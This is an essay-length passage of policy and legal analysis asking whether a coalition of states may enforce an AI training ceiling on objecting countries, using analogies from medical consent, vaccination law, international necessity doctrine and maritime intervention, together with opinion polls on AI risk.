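Relatives often fail to predict which treatment a patient would choose. Researchers test this by describing an imaginary illness to a patient, asking what treatment the patient would want, and separately asking a relative to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs, found that relatives and other chosen representatives were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement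 of 71 percent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 percent. One study it covers linked earlier discussion to better predictions, so talking may sometimes help.

A high rate of agreement can hide failures to predict refusals, the cases that matter most. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients and their companions at a Michigan emergency department. Companions predicted with 96 percent accuracy whether the patient would want thrombolysis. But 195 patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Companions correctly identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

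The companions were much worse at predicting whether patients would join a clinical trial. For one type of trial they were right 49 percent of the time, about the same as chance, yet they rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average. A worldwide halt on AI is untried, so it resembles the trial more than the standard drug, and a coalition should not rely on its own certainty that other countries would agree.

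Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried replacing relatives' predictions of what patients want with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and relatives in 78.4 percent of the same cases.

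This result helps the case for imposing AI rules, because it suggests that outsiders with good survey data might predict what a country's people want about as well as their own government can. But the rule for predicting patients' wishes gives everyone the majority's answer, so it is wrong about every patient with an unusual wish. Shalowitz and colleagues also leave open whether it matters more which decisions get made or who makes them. If people are entitled to the final say, as Enoch argues, predicting their wishes more accurately does not give outsiders the right to decide for them.

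### A hundred unconscious patients

Suppose 100 unconscious stroke patients arrive at a hospital. As in the American survey, 78 would want the drug, and for simplicity the other 22 would refuse it. The doctor cannot tell which patients would want it. Treating everyone gives 22 patients a drug they would have refused, while treating nobody leaves 78 without a drug they would have wanted. Treating everyone is better unless an unwanted treatment is more than about three and a half times as bad as a missed one (78 ÷ 22 ≈ 3.5).

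Then a nurse looks through the patients' wallets and finds that 15 of the 22 carry a card refusing the drug.

| What the doctor does | Patients who get what they would choose | Treated against their wishes | Denied a treatment they would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats nobody | 22 | 0 | 78 |
| Treats everyone | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Treats everyone without a card | 93 | 7 | 0 |

The cards make the presumption more reliable for the 85 patients without one, since 78 of them, or 92 percent, would agree. For the 15 who carry a card, the chance of agreement drops from 78 percent to nearly zero. The doctor can't treat those 15 on the ground that most people would agree, because the card is better evidence of what these particular patients want.

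If the patients were awake, the doctor could avoid all 22 mistakes by asking. This is partly why the comment on § 16 of the Restatement (Third) warns against relying on generally reliable predictions. Simons calls actual consent the "gold standard" because it rests on proof of what this person wants. If a good prediction were enough, someone could start a form of sexual intimacy without asking because most partners would allow it. Geisinger reports that the drafters are cautious because they want people to ask, and because their test concerns how a reasonable person would see this particular individual, which can't be learned from an average.

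The right to refuse treatment is most useful to people who want something unusual, since nobody is likely to force an unwanted treatment on those who agree with the majority. If the majority's preference settled the matter, the people who need the right would lose it. Simons adds that a refusal should count in law whatever the reason for it, so a doctor who ignored a signed refusal from someone who was merely afraid of needles should be liable for battery.

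The doctor can treat 85 patients and leave 15 alone, but a coalition that closes a country's data centres closes them for everyone who lives there. It could not exempt the residents who objected, even if it knew who they were.

### What people have told pollsters about AI

Pollsters have asked many people about AI, but rarely about the rules that a coalition would impose. Politico polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States in September 2026. The results below come from a Russian-language report, Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most residents of six countries saw AI as a threat to humanity"). The American results come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from a study of voters that Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote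 Next Week*.

| Subject | Where | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat to human survival | United States | 73 percent concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Six Western countries | 55 to 65 percent call it moderate, substantial or almost inevitable | Vesti.az |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies | United States | 86 percent in favour | Quinnipiac University Poll |
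| Companies building superintelligent AI | United States | More than half of voters opposed | Mousicos |
| Slowing AI down, or building more powerful models | Six Western countries | 45 to 51 percent would slow it, 31 to 40 percent would build | Vesti.az |

These results show strong support for making AI safer, and they suggest that a government which dismisses the danger may disagree with its own people. But support seems to shrink as the proposal becomes more restrictive. Independent standards are very popular in the United States, whereas only about half of the public supports slowing development in any of the six countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that people in another American poll from September 2026 wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The comparison is rough, because the polls used different samples and questions.

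The ceiling in the 2025 draft agreement would come closer to stopping the development of new general-purpose models than to slowing it. People who oppose superintelligence might accept the ceiling if they were convinced that nothing milder would work, or they might decide that it meant giving up too much. These results don't show which they would do.

The share of Politico's respondents who see a serious risk of extinction falls from a clear majority to roughly a third if one leaves out those who called the risk moderate. On average, 25.8 percent called the risk moderate and 12 percent called extinction almost inevitable.

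Surveys limited to rich Western countries may mislead a coalition about the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and that in 34 of them more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that worry was high in Western countries. People who like AI may still want limits on it, but a coalition could not take fear of AI in Germany as evidence of fear in Indonesia.

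### Support for safety and support for foreign enforcement

A search found no poll that asked people whether other countries should enforce AI limits against their own government. A coalition would need an answer to this question most, and support for safety standards does not provide one. A person may want strict building regulations and still object to inspectors from a neighbouring country forcing their way in.

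The closest evidence is a 2025 Pew Research Center survey about trust in 25 countries. A median of 55 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The medians for the United States and China, which would run the draft agreement, were 37 percent and 27 percent. People who distrust a regulator may still accept a particular rule, but their distrust is a reason to expect less support for a ceiling once they learn who would enforce it.

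Support may also depend on whether a rule binds rival countries. Among Donald Trump's voters in the Politico poll, 44 percent wanted to slow AI down, while 40 percent thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if that brought extra risk. Some of that 40 percent might accept a limit that China had to obey too.

Answers to medical surveys can change greatly with the details of the question. *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research* (Stassen, Rambharose and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 807 people in the Western Cape province of South Africa. Only 32 percent agreed that learning about a new treatment can be so important that researchers may enrol patients without permission, but 58 percent supported starting treatment before consent in research that an ethics committee had approved. If the research offered them a direct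 benefit, 68 percent would be willing to take part without consenting, compared with 49 percent if it could benefit only others.

A coalition that wanted to know whether people would agree would therefore have to tell them who would enforce the rules, how, and what harm this could cause. It could assign people at random to read different descriptions, as the stroke research did. One group would read that their own government had proposed to interrupt a dangerous training run. A second would read that foreign states wanted to interrupt it because they could not reach anyone in the government, and a third that foreign states wanted to interrupt it after the government had refused. Half of each group would read about cutting a data centre's connections and the other half about bombing it. If support was about as high in the second group as in the first but far lower in the third, people would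 be accepting something like the emergency doctrine while rejecting imposed rules.

Even a careful survey would be hard to interpret in some countries, because people who live under a dictatorship may be afraid to tell a stranger that their government is wrong.

### When a majority disagrees with its government

Suppose such a survey found that 60 percent of adults in an objecting state favoured foreign enforcement. The government could no longer say it was defending its people's wishes, and the coalition would have a strong case for demanding a referendum or a vote in parliament.

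The survey would not give the coalition authority to act. If most residents of a block of flats say in a survey that they want a new boiler, a plumber still can't break in and fit one over the manager's objection. The residents can instruct or replace the manager at a residents' meeting. Voters can likewise replace their government, but those who want a halt may have voted for it because of taxes or schools, and may care more about those than about AI. In an election they have to choose between whole programmes, whereas in a survey they can support a policy without giving anything up.

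Some people would also accept for themselves what they do not approve of in general. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008) reviewed surveys about enrolling unconscious patients in research. In one American survey, 57 percent said they would take part without consenting, but 51 percent approved of such research in general. In another, the figures were 50 and 42 percent. Similarly, a citizen might welcome a foreign-imposed halt to AI development for his own sake but deny that foreigners may impose it on his neighbours.

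The majority's agreement does not mean that the minority consents. If 35 percent of a country's 50 million adults want more powerful models, as in parts of the Politico poll, then 17.5 million people want the opposite of a halt. Democracies do bind minorities, but those minorities had a vote, and this minority would have had no vote on the coalition's rule. A coalition could truthfully say that most people in the country agreed with it, but not that the country had consented.

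### Asking patients after the event

In a medical trial that uses deferred consent, researchers enrol an unconscious patient, start the treatment, and later ask the patient or a representative for permission to continue and to use the data. A refusal can end the patient's participation, but it cannot undo treatment already given.

Most people seem to accept presumed consent for emergency research. *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness* (Bentzer, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,086 Swedish adults, in 2020 and 2023, about emergency research that had to start before anyone could consult their family. Of these, 82 percent said they would definitely or probably take part if they were unable to consent, and 4 percent did not know. The researchers stress that a fifth were not positive and that people must always have a way to opt out or withdraw. Asked who would best represent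 their wishes, 81 percent chose a close relative and fewer than 1 percent chose an unrelated legal representative, such as a lawyer.

People who have actually been through such a trial are often positive too. Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022), in *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that the practice is most acceptable if the risk is low, the time for treatment is short and the patient may benefit. One of these studies followed an American trial that gave plasma to patients with severe bleeding before they reached hospital. It surveyed 93 patients and representatives without telling them the trial's result:

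- 90.3 percent were glad of the enrolment.
- 88.2 percent agreed with enrolling them, or the patient they represented, without prior consent.
- 81.7 percent agreed with using the exception for the trial in general.

These percentages correspond to about 84, 82 and 76 people, so at least eight people were glad about what had happened to them but did not endorse the practice that led to it.

Unconscious research patients had not refused anything, however. Psychiatric patients admitted to hospital against their will are more like a country that objects, because many said no at the time. In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed that forced treatment is justified if the patient, once recovered, would be grateful for it, an idea that became known as the thank-you theory.

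The evidence for the theory is mixed. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010) followed involuntary patients in eleven European countries. After three months, between 46 and 86 percent thought their admission had been right, depending on the country. In an earlier English study by Priebe and colleagues (2009), only 40 percent thought so after a year. William Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed American patients on admission and again after discharge. About half of those who at first denied needing hospital later said they had needed it. But the patients who faced coercion did not seem grateful for the experience, even when they had changed their minds about needing care.

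The people of an objecting state might not thank the coalition afterwards. Even if they came to believe that the danger had been real, they might still resent the way foreigners had treated them.

### The people who do not answer

Approval rates include only the patients who reply. Suppose researchers enrol 100 unconscious patients in a trial. Thirty die, 20 cannot be found or ignore the questionnaire, and 45 of the remaining 50 approve. The published approval rate is 90 percent, but the rate among all 100 patients could be anywhere from 45 percent, if none of the other 50 would have approved, to 95 percent, if all of them would have.

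Real studies have gaps of this size. In one American study of heart attack and stroke trials that Fitzpatrick and colleagues reviewed, 176 of 540 patients or their representatives took part. In the eleven-country psychiatric study, 2,326 patients gave a first interview and 1,613 were still answering three months later. Only 50 percent of the people invited to the Swedish survey responded, so its 1,714 willing participants made up 41 percent of those invited.

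People who do not reply probably differ from those who do. Catherine Shine, who swore off hospitals after her forced intubation, would probably not have returned a hospital's questionnaire. But silence does not prove disapproval, since others may not reply because they are busy, still ill or content.

Researchers sometimes ask the families of patients who died. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, a 2026 follow-up to a trial of resuscitation after cardiac arrest, found that bereaved relatives were no more critical than survivors, although the researchers had expected them to be. Of all respondents, 81.3 percent were positive and three people, or 9.4 percent, disagreed. Those percentages imply only about 32 respondents, and a relative's approval does not show what the dead patient would have thought. In the South African survey, however, only 35 percent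 agreed that researchers could keep a dead patient's data without the next of kin's consent.

Missing answers can also make the case for intervening look weaker than it is. A defender of intervention can fairly say that surveys of survivors will never include the people harmed most by a decision not to intervene, such as patients who died because a doctor respected their refusal.

Patients who recover can read their notes and often see what the doctors saved them from. If a coalition successfully stopped a country's training run, the country's people would see only that no catastrophe had happened, just as their government had predicted. Whether they agreed afterwards would depend largely on whether they already believed in the danger. Anyone killed during the enforcement could not answer, nor could anyone who died of a disease that the stopped system might have cured.

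### Why later gratitude is not permission

People may be grateful afterwards for an unjustified decision because, by luck, it turned out well. If a thief steals your plane ticket and the plane crashes, you may be very glad that you missed the flight. The theft was still wrong, because the thief had no right to the ticket and did not know that the plane would crash.

A defender can reply that a doctor or a coalition, unlike the thief, acts to help and can foresee the gratitude. In a 1972 essay on paternalism, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin similarly described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of them. If recovered patients reliably endorse a treatment, their answers are good evidence of what similar patients would want, and doctors should use that evidence when a new patient arrives unconscious.

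Expected later agreement is a much weaker justification if the patient has refused. Imagine 100 capable patients who all refuse an operation, where past experience suggests 60 would be grateful afterwards. The surgeon cannot tell which 60 when deciding whether to operate. If later gratitude made an operation permissible, a surgeon who operated on all 100 would have acted permissibly towards 60 and wronged the other 40, despite having the same evidence about each. If Georgette Malette had thanked the doctor who ignored her refusal card and saved her life, she would presumably not have sued him, but her thanks would not have changed what he knew when he read the card.

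An intervention can also produce the approval that later seems to justify it. This may be harmless with a psychotic patient, because treatment restores the ability to judge, which is a good reason to trust the patient's later view over the earlier one. If a government was capable of deciding when it refused, there is no such reason to trust its people's later opinion over that refusal. The people may have learned something new or adapted to a situation they could not change. If the coalition had also replaced the government or influenced the press, the people's approval would do very little to justify the intervention.

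American regulators stopped accepting deferred consent, which is sought after a patient has been enrolled in a study, in 1993 because it was not legally equivalent to informed consent, as Lecouturier and colleagues recount. A patient who agrees afterwards is agreeing only to remain in the study. The emergency research rule of 1996 instead relies on safeguards that researchers must put in place before they enrol anyone.

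International law makes a similar distinction between consent given before or during an act and agreement given afterwards. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state's valid consent before or during an otherwise wrongful act makes the act lawful within the limits of that consent. The Commission's commentary treats later agreement as a waiver, by which the state gives up its right to complain. If a coalition disabled a country's data centre and a later government thanked it, that government could drop the country's claim for compensation, but the coalition would still need to show that it had been entitled to act when it did.

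## Can danger to other countries justify the rules without anyone's consent?

A patient who refuses a blood transfusion mostly endangers herself, whereas a country that builds superintelligence would also endanger people elsewhere, who never accepted the risk and have no vote there. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it strengthens the coalition's case for imposing the rules. Mill thought the traveller at the bridge should be free to risk his own life, but he also held that society may coerce people to stop them from harming others.

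Medical law makes a similar distinction. In England a magistrate can order a patient with infectious tuberculosis to stay in hospital, but cannot order the patient to take the drugs. The detention is justified because it protects other people, so it does not depend on presuming that the patient consented.

### Naming the real ground

The Restatement (Third) advises courts to name a real defence, such as self-defence or necessity, rather than invent consent for someone who has objected. The American Law Institute's 2019 draft calls such fictional consent an "especially troublesome" category.

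Whether a coalition justifies its action by consent or by necessity affects what it has to prove and what it owes afterwards. The draft repeats the maxim that "no legal injury is done to a person who consents". Under that maxim, a country that had really agreed to have its data centre closed would have nothing to complain about. If the coalition closed the data centre out of necessity, the country would have suffered a loss and might have a claim to compensation. A coalition that invented consent would avoid both paying compensation and giving its reasons.

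The 2025 draft agreement relies on self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think a state may also strike first if an attack is about to begin. They often cite a standard from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces entered the United States and destroyed a ship supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

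An ordinary training run does not meet this standard, because the danger comes from a possible accident and the developers do not mean to attack anyone. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq and said it was defending itself against future nuclear weapons, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A coalition that bombed a data centre because of what a later system might do would have much the same difficulty claiming self-defence. Its claim would be stronger if a government were using an AI system to disable other countries' power grids.

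### A vaccination order in Cambridge

In February 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's board of health ordered all inhabitants who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to be vaccinated, free of charge. Henning Jacobson refused and was prosecuted. He offered to prove that vaccination quite often did lasting harm and had harmed both him and his son, but the trial judge excluded his evidence, and the court fined him five dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905).

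Justice Harlan wrote in the court's opinion that a community may protect itself against an epidemic "upon the principle of self-defense, of paramount necessity". He did not claim that Jacobson had in any sense agreed. He compared the order with quarantine. If a ship arrives with yellow fever or cholera on board, the authorities may sometimes hold an apparently healthy passenger against his will until they are sure the danger has passed.

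Harlan also accepted that some doctors thought vaccination useless or harmful. He held that the legislature had to choose between these views, and that judges should not overrule its choice unless the law had no real connection with public health or plainly invaded a fundamental right. This reasoning supports restricting AI because it allows a government to act against a danger that some experts deny, and to restrain people who have not yet harmed anyone.

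The experts of 1905 had much better evidence, however. A footnote to the opinion gives figures from an 1870–71 epidemic in the German city of Chemnitz. Smallpox infected 1.77 percent of vaccinated inhabitants and 46.3 percent of those who had neither been vaccinated nor had the disease before. Nobody can make such a comparison between countries with and without a ceiling on training runs.

Jacobson also lived under the government that made the rule. Harlan refused to let a minority defy the local authorities while "enjoying the general protection afforded by an organized local government". The people of Massachusetts elected the legislature that passed the vaccination law, but an objecting country has no part in electing a foreign coalition. The U.S. Supreme Court also described a state's power to make such laws as covering matters completely within its territory. Massachusetts could fine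 Jacobson, but it could not have sent officers to vaccinate people in New Hampshire, even if smallpox was spreading quickly there.

The decision therefore supports a government that limits its own AI companies against their wishes and on disputed evidence. By analogy with quarantine, it also supports border measures, such as a coalition refusing to sell chips to a country without safety rules or blocking that country's AI services from coalition networks. These measures may fail, since an escaped AI system could cross a network before anyone closed it, whereas cholera had to arrive with a traveller. Even if they do fail, *Jacobson* gives the coalition no authority to use force inside another country.

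The penalty in *Jacobson* was mild as well. Jacobson's lawyers told the court that no American state vaccinated people by force, and Massachusetts only fined those who refused. A tariff on a country that rejected the ceiling would be more comparable to that fine than seizing its chips. Harlan also thought courts could protect an adult for whom vaccination would be dangerous. A coalition that followed his reasoning would allow exceptions to its ceiling, such as for a country that needed a large model to design drugs during a pandemic.

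In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson* to uphold the forced sterilisation of a young woman whom Virginia had classed as feeble-minded. Justice Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Protecting the public can be used to justify much worse coercion than vaccination, so a coalition that relies on this reason has to accept limits from another source.

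### Necessity between states

International law has its own doctrine of necessity, which does not require a shared government. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility sets out when a state may break an obligation to another state without being responsible for a wrong. It has four main conditions:

- The act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
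- It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation does not itself exclude a plea of necessity.
- The state that acts did not contribute to the emergency.

A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a defence for breaking an obligation to a "less imperilled" state. That description fits a flood or a famine better than superintelligence, which would endanger the people of the country that built it as much as anyone else.

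*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an article on cyber operations, warns that the plea of necessity is easy to abuse because it can be used against a country that has done nothing wrong. Germany pleaded necessity when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law.

The leading judgment on necessity is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part because it feared for the region's wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. It later argued that necessity justified stopping.

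The judges agreed that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but they rejected the plea. They did not decide which side had the better science. They held that Hungary's uncertainty about the effects of the dams, however serious, could not establish that a peril existed, and that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. But they accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if the evidence at the time showed that the delay made it no less "certain and inevitable".

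A coalition could argue that this rule covers superintelligence. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the institute that produced that year's draft, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right about present methods, catastrophe is virtually inevitable once someone builds superintelligence. But most experts who take the danger seriously give it a probability well short of certainty, and a 10 percent chance of extinction, though terrible, does not make extinction inevitable.

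The coalition has a better argument if it treats the risk itself as the peril. The judges noted that "peril" evokes the idea of risk, which distinguishes it from damage. A man forced to play Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver is in grave peril before he pulls the trigger, although he will probably survive. If good evidence showed that a particular training run had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone next week, a court might well find a grave and imminent peril. The Commission's commentary allows some uncertainty about the future, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. For a permanent ceiling, however, the coalition has mostly expert opinion about systems that do not exist yet, which is closer to the evidence Hungary had.

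Hungary also had other ways to protect Budapest's water. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below the dam, or purified the river water. The judges held that the higher cost of purification did not matter. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also under way. Similarly, a coalition that could still withhold chips, offer inspections or negotiate could not claim that bombing a data centre was the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

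The judges added that even if there was a necessity, Hungary had helped to bring it about. In 1989 it asked for faster work on the dams, then decided three months later to suspend the work. The United States and China would face a similar objection if they led a coalition. Their companies are the leading competitors in AI, and a government that feels forced to keep up could say those companies created the emergency. A country with no AI industry could plead necessity more convincingly, but it would have little power to enforce a rule.

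Even with strong evidence, Article 25 is a poor basis for an air strike. Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, such as the ban on aggression. The Commission also said that Article 25 does not settle whether states may use force for humanitarian reasons without the Security Council's approval. *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations* (2021) reports that some scholars would allow a plea of necessity in such cases. The plea is easier to make for a brief cyber operation that cuts a data centre's connections without causing damage, since this may not count as a use of force.

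A state does not need to plead necessity to justify most trade restrictions. A state that never promised to sell chips breaks no obligation by refusing to sell them. If it has made such a promise through the World Trade Organization, the trade rules include exceptions for essential security interests. A state might plead necessity for harsher economic measures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as seizing another government's property abroad.

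### Can a state be obliged to regulate AI already?

If an objecting state has broken international law, other states may respond with countermeasures. These are temporary breaches of obligations owed to that state, and they may not involve force. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious and irreversible harm.

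If this is correct, a government that did nothing about the danger would be acting unlawfully, and injured states could respond with economic pressure. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle requires. A duty to reduce the risk is also much less specific than a duty to accept the 2025 ceiling. The sceptical state could argue that it had met its legal duty through its scientific panel, its audits and its promise to stop if the danger grew. The same duty would bind the United States and China.

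The precautionary principle gives a government a reason to regulate its own companies before the science is settled. Acting against another country's territory is harder to justify. Hungary could not rely on scientific uncertainty even to abandon work on its own side of the Danube, because it had promised Czechoslovakia that it would do the work.

### Burning the *Torrey Canyon*

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Its oil threatened the English coast. After other methods failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil still on board. The crew had already left, and no country protested.

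Two years later, governments agreed on rules for such cases in the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969). It allows a coastal state to act against a foreign ship after an accident if oil pollution poses a grave and imminent danger to its coast or related interests. The convention came into force in 1975, according to a summary of the convention by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. A 1973 protocol extended the rules to other hazardous substances.

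This is a closer match for AI than vaccination is, because the danger comes from outside the threatened state. The convention also addresses many of the questions a coalition would face. The table applies its main conditions to the permanent ceiling in the 2025 draft and to an emergency in which an AI system has escaped and is spreading.

| Condition in the convention | Permanent ceiling | Escaped AI system |
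|---|---|---|
| An accident has happened or is about to cause material damage | Applies without any accident | The escape is the accident |
| The danger to the acting state is grave and imminent | Disputed | Likely, if the system can do serious harm |
| The acting state first consults the state where the ship is registered, except in extreme urgency | There is time to consult | The coalition should call first, but may act if waiting would be too dangerous |
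| The measures are proportionate and stop once they have worked | No fixed end | Connections can return after containment |
| The acting state pays for damage from excessive measures | The coalition could promise this | The coalition could promise this |

Two limits in the convention weaken it as a precedent for a coalition. First, it applies on the high seas, where no country is sovereign, but most data centres are on national territory. It would fit a data centre on a barge in international waters much better. Second, it exempts warships and other state ships on non-commercial service. By analogy, a coalition could act against a private company's data centre but not against a military one, which might be just as dangerous.

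The convention binds only the states that joined it, so it is an example of governments consenting in advance to emergency action. Britain acted before the convention existed and nobody objected, which a defender of imposed rules could cite as a precedent for acting without consent. But Britain destroyed an abandoned wreck, which is a smaller intrusion on another country than bombing a working port in Liberia would have been.

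The test of proportion would be hard to apply to extinction. Article V of the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* requires a state to consider the extent and probability of the damage, the likelihood that its measures will work, and the harm they may cause. The length of the coastline limits the damage from an oil spill, but eight billion lives may be at stake with superintelligence. A strike that reduced the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would then save 800,000 lives on average. By that calculation, the coalition could justify killing thousands of people for a tiny reduction in risk.

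The same calculation has to include what the strike might cause. If the strike had a one in a thousand chance of starting a war that killed 800 million people, the expected deaths would also be 800,000, and the benefit would disappear. Nobody can estimate either probability that accurately. The arithmetic alone could therefore justify almost anything, so the requirements of a real accident, prior consultation and the least harmful effective measure are more important for AI than for oil.

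Oil tankers also offer an example of economic pressure. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the United States decided to phase tankers without double hulls out of its waters. It did not need permission from the countries where the ships were registered, since their owners could sail elsewhere. The rule still had great influence abroad, because few tanker companies wanted to lose the American market. A coalition could similarly require safety audits for any AI service entering its markets.

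### Who is imposing on whom?

Supporters of a halt can argue that AI developers were the first to act without consent. If a company trains a system that might kill people in every country, it imposes that risk on people who were never asked. A coalition that stops the company would then be protecting those people, much as a bystander might grab the arm of a man about to fire a gun into a crowd.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues provide some evidence for this view in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards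 bodies.

On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no further measures. Their definition of catastrophe included a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so the figure does not estimate the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The survey helps to show that people other than the developers would bear much of the risk, but it would not by itself satisfy the test in the Danube case.

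People who want superintelligence can reply that a halt is an imposition too. Someone with an incurable disease may be willing to accept considerable risk for the chance of a cure. Even if nobody has a right to a cure that does not exist, the coalition would be stopping people who are trying to produce one. Someone who holds back a swimmer on the way to save a drowning child does more than fail to help the child.

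The patient can accept a dangerous operation for himself, but nobody can test superintelligence only on volunteers. If it escapes human control, his neighbours may die with him, but if they insist on a halt, he may die of a disease that the system could have cured. Whichever choice governments make, some people will bear a serious loss that they did not accept.

The two losses differ in scale and in how far they can be reversed. A government can lift a halt after a year, when most people will still be alive to benefit, but nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good reason to delay when the danger is high and a delay would reduce it. It is a weaker reason for a halt with no end date, because deaths from ordinary disease continue as long as the halt does.

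### Why everyone cannot have a veto

*Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medical practice typically involves one patient. A government cannot limit the risks of superintelligence to the people who want it.

In "Informed Consent Out of Context" (2006), which discusses engineering, land use and business, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that the medical idea of informed consent does not work when a decision affects a whole group. Often no one can say precisely who belongs to the group, and giving every member a veto over, for example, an engineering project is unrealistic.

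With AI the group is easy to identify because it includes everyone, but this makes the second problem worse. If one person in a million would veto superintelligence and another one in a million would veto a halt, each choice would face 8,000 vetoes in a world of eight billion people. Supporters of a halt could say that only the builders need to obtain consent, because not building is the default. But farming and the industrial revolution went ahead without universal consent, and a rule requiring it would have prevented both.

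Hansson mainly objected that informed consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should take part in the whole decision, including developing alternatives. If the United States and China presented a finished text and asked everyone else to sign, they would be treating other countries much as a surgeon treats a patient with a consent form. Governments could meet this objection by treating the 2025 draft as a starting point and letting other countries rewrite it. A country might then reject the ceiling but propose shared inspections or a limit on one kind of AI research.

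If Hansson is right, an objecting state has no automatic veto over measures against a danger it shares with others, but the coalition cannot automatically impose its own plan either. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, each state can still refuse to be bound by a treaty, but that right does not permit it to expose other countries to any risk it likes. Someone has to weigh the risks and losses on both sides, and it is difficult to trust a rival to do that.

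### When the enforcer is a rival

Unlike a surgeon, who normally has no reason to want a patient to be weaker, states often want their rivals to be weaker, and a rule against dangerous AI can serve that purpose. Suppose a port's health officer also owned a shipping line and ordered a competitor's ship into quarantine. His interest wouldn't prove him wrong, since there might really be cholera on board, but the captain would have good reason to ask for a different doctor.

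An interest in its own safety does not count against a country that imposes the rules. Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon* to protect its own beaches, and both self-defence and necessity assume that a state is protecting something it values. The worry is that the country could also gain in ways unrelated to safety. Under the 2025 draft, existing chatbots could keep running while new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP were prohibited. If an American company had already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, it could keep selling that model, which used a hundred times as much computation as any newcomer could use without an exemption.

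The coalition could remove some of this advantage by giving countries that accepted the ceiling access to its best existing models on equal terms, and by promising never to use chips it seized. Trade restrictions need the same scrutiny as force, because a ban on chip sales may benefit the coalition's own companies more than a bomb would, even though it does far less damage.

Compensation would also test whether the coalition believed its own claims about the danger. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if necessity had justified its decision. The fourteen-day pause described earlier would cost about $67 million. If the coalition thought the training run had even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. A pause that removed this risk would cost about $8,400 for each life saved. American agencies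 commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a coalition that refused to pay would cast doubt on its own estimate of the risk.

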